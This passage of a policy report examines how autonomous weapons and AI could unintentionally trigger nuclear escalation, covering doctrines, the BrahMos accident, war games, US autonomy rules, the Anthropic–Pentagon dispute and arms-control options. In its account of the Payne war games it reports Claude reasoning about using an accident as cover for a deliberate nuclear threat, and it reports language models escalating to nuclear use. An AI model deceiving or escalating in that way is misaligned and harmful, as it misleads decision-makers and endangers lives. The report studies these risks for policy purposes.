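A government with a threshold of 0.9 would still wait, but one with a threshold of 0.6 would now prefer to strike. In peacetime, the same strike would raise an initial estimate of 0.1% only to about 0.8%. The estimate would also rise less if leaders expected accidents. If leaders in the crisis believed that an opponent with no nuclear plans would hit such a radar 40% of the time, their estimate would rise only to 33%. This is one reason Acton and his co-authors want leaders to learn about entanglement before a war.

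The model leaves out options other than striking or waiting, such as moving missiles or asking for an explanation, and the chance that waiting even ten minutes may bring better information. It also leaves out the nuclear taboo, fear, and disagreements within a government. It holds *p* fixed, although an alert on one side can raise the other side's estimate of it. Nobody can measure L1 and L2, and a state with secure submarines could lose at least as much by striking first as by being struck, which would put the threshold at 1 or higher. The model can show which changes make a crisis more dangerous, but it cannot predict when a real government would attack.

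### Doctrines in Russia and North Korea

Two nuclear powers have recently widened the range of non-nuclear attacks that they say could lead them to use nuclear weapons. One is Russia, where President Putin approved a new policy on 19 November 2024, published in English by the Russian Foreign Ministry as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". The new version allows it against a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

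The new policy also mentions reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons across Russia's border. A stray missile would not meet that description, but a software fault that sent a large swarm in the wrong direction might. Wan describes the changes as a means of deterring NATO, so they are partly a threat meant to influence Western decisions about Ukraine. Russia has since acted with more restraint than the policy's text suggests, including in its response to Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and refineries.

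North Korea's September 2022 law goes further, allowing nuclear use when an attack on the country's nuclear command or on "important strategic targets" has happened or is imminent, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. If an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system, the law says a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically", Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* reports. "Automatically" could refer to a machine, but it could equally mean standing orders to officers.

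APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, concludes that these clauses greatly increase the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, considers the strategy's central tenets unchanged since 2013. Both can be right, because an old strategy becomes more dangerous if officers have orders to carry it out without waiting for confirmation. South Korea's Kill Chain plan adds to the risk, since each side intends to strike when the other's attack appears imminent. If a South Korean drone strayed towards a North Korean command bunker during a crisis, North Korea's leaders could take it as confirmation of the attack they already feared.

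### The BrahMos accident

On 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. It flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing no one. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, then in August dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. This was not an unintended autonomous action, because no software chose the target, but Pakistan would have faced the same questions if software had been responsible.

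Pakistan could easily detect the missile and tell where it came from. Its air force said it had begun tracking the missile over India and followed it until it crashed about seven minutes later. Pakistan also had reason to think India had not meant to attack. India had fired only one missile, which carried no live warhead and hit nothing of military value, and there was no crisis at the time. Because the flight was so short, Pakistani leaders made their main decisions after the impact, when they knew how little damage the missile had done.

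Pakistan may still have come close to responding. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something seemed wrong. Pakistan then protested publicly and demanded a joint investigation.

India did not publicly admit the launch until 11 March, two days after the crash and a day after Pakistan had announced it, so India's explanation cannot account for Pakistan's restraint. The accident therefore shows that a nuclear power can correctly recognise a mistake without help from the country that made it, at least in peacetime. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war. During the fighting of May 2025, India was deliberately firing missiles deep into Pakistan, and false reports online were confusing the public. An accidental BrahMos would have looked like all the other missiles, and if it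 had hit a nuclear storage site, Pakistan would have had little reason to suspect an accident.

### What war games have shown

RAND, an American research institute, held a war game for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players representing China let AI make many battlefield decisions, while those representing the United States and Japan left more decisions to people and relied more on uncrewed vehicles. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes how the fighting escalated. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which puzzled the American players. China later sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, and China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

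RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but in the foundation's account, people's misjudgements seem at least as important. China may have considered attacks on uncrewed vehicles a low-risk way to apply pressure, but its opponents responded by killing people. Nobody used nuclear weapons. The outcome of a single game depends heavily on its players, and this one predates today's AI models, so it is mainly useful as an early illustration of how two sides can disagree about what an attack on a machine means.

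In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several language models play the leaders of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a newer study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

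Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. The program disclosed the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the resulting action. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of an accident. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned it into an attack with the whole arsenal. Accidents were most dangerous when deliberate escalation had already brought the two sides close to all-out war.

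Claude's written reasoning included the option of using its own accidental escalation as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, which is also a reason to distrust an opponent who claims an accident. The games did not test whether an opponent would have believed an honest explanation, because the accidents stayed secret.

The 95% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Twelve of the 21 games also had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced one. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

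*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test that used single decisions instead of long games. The researchers gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with different countries and wordings. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, but no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9%. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

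Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would include nuclear use. That is still less than half of Payne's figure, so the rules, the deadlines and the choice of models probably matter too.

Many experts object that these studies test a role no government will give to AI. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share it. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Payne agrees that "no one proposes" letting language models make such decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear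 powers have promised to keep humans in control of those decisions.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the games as forecasts of a machine launching nuclear weapons. It applies less to AI used as an adviser, since armed forces already use language models to sort intelligence and prepare options. If a stray drone hit a warning radar, a president might read an AI-written summary of the evidence within minutes. A summary that called the strike a likely prelude to nuclear attack could raise the president's estimate of *p*, even though a person would still make the decision.

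## Technical safeguards, military rules and international agreements

Preventing an unintended strike is safer than having to persuade the victim that it was an accident. Engineers can build limits into a weapon, and commanders can restrict how their forces use it. But each limit reduces a force's speed, reach or secrecy, and rival powers have agreed on very few of them.

### Safeguards and their military cost

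| Safeguard | Failures it addresses | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Misrecognition, and orders that leave something out | Mobile targets can leave the area before the weapon finds them |
| Safe behaviour on a lost link | Stale orders | An opponent can stop an attack by jamming |
| Authenticated recall | Stale orders, and mistakes that commanders notice in time | The link can fail under jamming, and stolen keys would let an opponent recall the weapons |
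| Agreement between independent sensors | Misrecognition and deception | Heavier, more expensive weapons that miss more real targets |
| Adversarial testing | Deception, takeover and unexpected interactions | Slower fielding, with new tests after each update |
| Separate nuclear and non-nuclear networks | Spread of malicious code, and attacks on shared systems | Duplicate satellites and links |

A weapon that searches a smaller area for a shorter time has fewer chances to find something its commander did not expect. A drone that searches 500 square kilometres for two hours has 60 times the exposure of one that searches 50 square kilometres for 20 minutes. But a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour from the centre of the smaller area could leave it in six minutes.

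Early-warning radars are easier to protect because most are large, fixed and visible in commercial satellite images. Planners can load the radars' coordinates into a weapon and program it not to attack anything within, say, ten kilometres of them. An opponent could then shelter air defences inside that zone, and a weapon receiving spoofed navigation signals might enter the zone while its receiver showed a position outside it. Such zones would not protect mobile nuclear launchers, because the attacker does not know where they are.

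To plan for a lost link, designers can program a weapon to attack unless it receives an order to stop, or to attack only if it receives an order to continue. During the Cold War, American nuclear bomber crews followed the second, stricter rule, flying to a set point and turning back unless they received a coded order to go on. Suppose jamming cuts a cruise missile's link ten minutes before impact. If each order to continue stays valid for ten minutes, the missile can still strike, but nobody can cancel the attack. If the order expires after five minutes, the missile turns away and the jammer has defeated it. A compromise is to let the weapon continue without a link only against a fixed target that a person has already approved.

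A recall order needs proof of who sent it and when, or an opponent could forge one or replay an old one. Anyone who stole the keys used to authenticate these orders could turn back a whole salvo. The United States does not fit its operational nuclear missiles with a way to destroy them in flight, partly because an opponent might learn to use it. Giving each weapon its own key limits the damage from one theft, but separate keys would not help against a flaw in the mathematics behind the authentication, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

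Requiring independent sensors to agree reduces false alerts, and commanders can estimate how many more real targets the system will miss as a result. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, requiring a second sensor to agree removed nearly all the false alerts but doubled the number of missed launchers. Near an opponent's nuclear forces, most commanders could accept the additional misses unless they believed the launchers were about to fire.

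In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to make the weapon fail with decoys, false signals and tampered data. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 test missions, so a unit that updates its drones' software every two weeks would have to fly more than 2,000 a day to finish before the next update. Most of the testing therefore has to be done in simulation, which includes only the situations its designers thought of.

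A potential victim can separate its nuclear networks from its conventional ones without the attacker's help. If a satellite carries only nuclear warning data, an opponent has less reason to attack it in a conventional war, and a cyber agent that follows data from a regional missile defence system will not reach the satellite. But the owner has to pay for a second set of satellites or leave its conventional forces without the data. Some officials may also prefer to keep the systems entangled, hoping that fear of nuclear escalation will protect their satellites. Even an isolated network can be infected by code carried on a USB stick, as Stuxnet showed.

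These measures do little to stop opposing systems from provoking each other. An air-defence commander could require human approval before software switches on more than two reserve radars in ten minutes, but could not impose a similar pause on the enemy's drones. Waiting for approval could also leave a gap in the defence.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), turns several of the safeguards above into requirements. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator. Developers must test each weapon against opponents who adapt, and test it again after software changes. Operators must have clear ways to switch its functions on and off.

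Designers must also allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discussed the 2012 version. The 2023 revision kept this approach. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

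The directive's strongest check is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on who selects the target and how the weapon affects that target.

| Example | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Drone that hunts any radar of a certain type | Senior review, because a type of target is not a specific target |
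| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator selected | No senior review, because it counts as semi-autonomous |
| Supervised air-defence battery protecting a base | No senior review, but testing rules apply |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | No senior review, but testing rules apply |
| AI agent that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive |
| Targeting software that only advises an officer | Outside the directive, unless it forms part of a weapon system |

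Some of these gaps matter a great deal for strategic non-nuclear weapons. The directive excludes cyber agents, which have the broadest freedom to choose their own actions. An autonomous jammer that never went through senior review could blind an early-warning radar. The exemption for supervised defences would normally cover the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive gives no special protection to an opponent's nuclear warning or command systems.

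The policy is now under revision. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle. The paper also argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring some targeting software under the rules.

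Regular revision could close such gaps, but it could also loosen the rules. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress because it is department policy, not law. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if a new version of the directive shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The Pentagon is also under pressure to move quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027.

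### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms, and it refused on 26 February.

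Anthropic's chief executive explained its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the government makes military decisions and wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He wrote that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to domestic surveillance on civil liberties grounds and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI could do.

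Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as calling the demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. DW reports his words slightly more narrowly, as ruling out autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

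Under Secretary Emil Michael made the department's fuller case in a memorandum, which an appeals court later described. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's opinion. Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model and its guardrails. He also said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

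Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The government had issued two designations under different laws, and the courts split on them. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The majority held that the law covers a supplier that can restrict a product's function, even if its motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms.

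If both sides meant what they said about autonomous weapons, they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. The Pentagon has a strong argument that a force cannot base its plans on software that a supplier might restrict during a war. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard against unintended action, because the main American rule on autonomy is a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. Tests in which AI agents broke explicit rules also support Amodei's point about reliability, though few of those tests involved weapons.

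A contract with one supplier is a weak safeguard too. It does not bind competitors, and the Pentagon can switch to one that accepts its terms. The June memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the Pentagon's concern about reliability in wartime, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

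### Chinese, Russian and European positions

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In its position papers, such a weapon allows no human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. A radar-hunting drone with a working abort command would fall outside that definition. China could therefore support the ban and keep nearly every weapon an armed force would want.

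Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to define it. At the UN talks, Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. Its Geran-4 drones can follow a target after losing contact with their operator, so a strict international standard could restrict a weapon that Russia uses every month.

European governments disagree on how to regulate autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are among the leading supporters of a binding treaty. France and Germany have backed a two-part approach that would prohibit weapons operating entirely outside human control and regulate the others, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they can operate. Britain has long preferred non-binding guidance. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

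These positions would lead to different treatment of a drone that searches 50 square kilometres for one type of radar while an operator watches and can stop it. The United States would require senior review, and China's definition would permit the drone. Russia would leave the decision to national authorities, and the French and German approach would probably allow the drone with limits. None of the four positions would specifically prohibit it from attacking a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

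### What states have agreed

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty restricted long-range conventional missiles more directly than any other treaty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Both sides had to destroy all such missiles, so inspectors did not have to distinguish nuclear ones from conventional ones. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew.

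New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited American and Russian deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 each. It counted a conventional warhead on an intercontinental ballistic missile the same as a nuclear one, but it did not cover most of the weapons described here, such as conventional cruise missiles and drones. Its expiry still removed two useful protections: a requirement for regular notifications about strategic forces, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and a ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to check compliance.

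Agreements on military AI are newer and weaker. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement contains no means of verification, and it does not cover a conventional missile that selects a nuclear command post as its target, a cyber agent that disables a warning satellite, or an AI-written summary that persuades a president that an attack is coming.

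The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more of the problem. States that endorse it agree to test their systems and to be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early version included human control over nuclear use, but the final text does not.

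The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have brought more governments into the discussion without producing binding rules. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 attending countries signed the declaration, Reuters reported. Neither the United States nor China signed.

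The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. At the November 2026 review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia considered existing law sufficient.

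Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the final night. Treaty supporters first wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the draft included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but left open whether it would be binding. Russia still objected. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold supports a treaty, but his account matches Jurist's on the outcome.

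Government experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal status later. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The mandate commits states to drafting a text, but the United States or Russia can again block the text at the end. Even a strong text might do little about nuclear escalation, since the talks concern lethal weapons and the protection of people in war. The text would probably not cover an intrusion that shuts down a satellite ground station without hurting anyone.

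### Incident rules, hotlines and protected targets

Researchers at SIPRI and the European Leadership Network, along with Horowitz, have proposed narrower measures that do not require banning a class of weapons. These include rules for incidents involving autonomous systems, advance notification, hotlines for AI incidents and a promise not to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

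Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in 2021, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 agreement required the US and Soviet navies to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss incidents. An autonomous version could specify how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near an opponent's forces and how the two sides would handle a collision or shootdown. This would address the disagreement over attacks on uncrewed vehicles that appeared in RAND's war game. But the 1972 agreement governed navies at peace, and its rules would be of little use once fighting had started.

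Advance notification has worked well for missile tests. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had an agreement to announce launches of strategic ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. India and Pakistan have announced ballistic missile tests to each other under a 2005 agreement, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos that India launched by accident. States could extend such agreements to cruise missiles, gliders, large drone exercises and close approaches to satellites. However, states cannot announce accidents in advance, and an unannounced launch may look more threatening once they routinely announce tests.

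A hotline lets a government explain an accident within minutes if its leaders know what happened and choose to call. India and Pakistan already had a military hotline in 2022, but India did not publicly acknowledge the BrahMos launch for two days. In February 2023, China declined an American request for a call between defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Indian and Pakistani officers did use their hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. An AI-incident hotline would work better if governments agreed in advance what to report, how quickly, and which weapons to ground in the meantime.

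A promise not to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would cover the targets where a mistaken attack is most likely to cause a nuclear crisis. India and Pakistan offer a partial model. A 1988 agreement bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations and requires them to exchange lists of those installations every January. They exchanged lists again in January 2026, less than eight months after fighting each other.

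The same promise is harder to apply to command systems, because a full list of their parts would help an opponent plan an attack. Entanglement is another obstacle, because China would have to spare American satellites that were helping to stop its conventional missiles. The two sides would also have to settle whether cyber spying counts as an attack. A promise limited to early-warning satellites and fixed warning radars would avoid most of the secrecy problem, since rivals already know where these are. The European Leadership Network has proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, which could help them identify which other targets matter most.

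### Verification and the choice between a treaty and smaller steps

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile launchers, which inspectors can count. A software update that leaves no visible trace could change a drone from one that asks for approval before every attack to one that chooses its own targets. Inspectors given the code would still need to know whether every drone ran that version. If the software included a neural network, they could not establish from its weights how it would behave in every situation. The owner would also have to reveal which images and signals the weapon responds to, and an opponent could use that information to build better decoys.

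Governments could verify some things indirectly by restricting physical features, such as a drone's range or warhead, or by watching each other's exercises. They could also use cryptography to make logs more trustworthy. Each day an armed force would give its rival a digital fingerprint of its encrypted command logs, a short code that would change if anyone altered the originals. After an accident, the force could hand over the relevant log for the rival to check against the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had changed the log later, but not that it was originally complete or accurate.

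Supporters of a binding treaty argue that it could influence behaviour without perfect verification. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet it used almost none for more than two decades afterwards. Supporters of that treaty negotiated it outside the UN weapons convention to avoid the consensus rule, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. Unlike voluntary principles, a clear prohibition would also give engineers and officers a legal reason to refuse an unsafe system.

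The mine treaty also shows how such a ban can weaken. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomy is more useful to a modern force than mines are, and easier to hide. A treaty that the United States, Russia and China did not join might still protect civilians elsewhere but would not restrain the forces most likely to cause a nuclear crisis.

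Confidence-building measures require less trust because each side can benefit even if it suspects the other of hiding something. A government that keeps its drones away from an opponent's warning radars reduces its own risk of nuclear war, and the opponent can see whether the radars are intact. But a government can abandon these measures overnight, just when a war makes them most valuable. Even talks can be fragile, as when China suspended nuclear arms control discussions with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

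The narrower measures are the better place to start for reducing the risk of a stray attack on nuclear forces. They can cover cyber operations and jamming, which the UN talks largely leave out, and two rivals can adopt them without waiting for 126 other states. A treaty remains the stronger option for protecting civilians from autonomous weapons, and nuclear powers can exchange a list of radars while states negotiate one.
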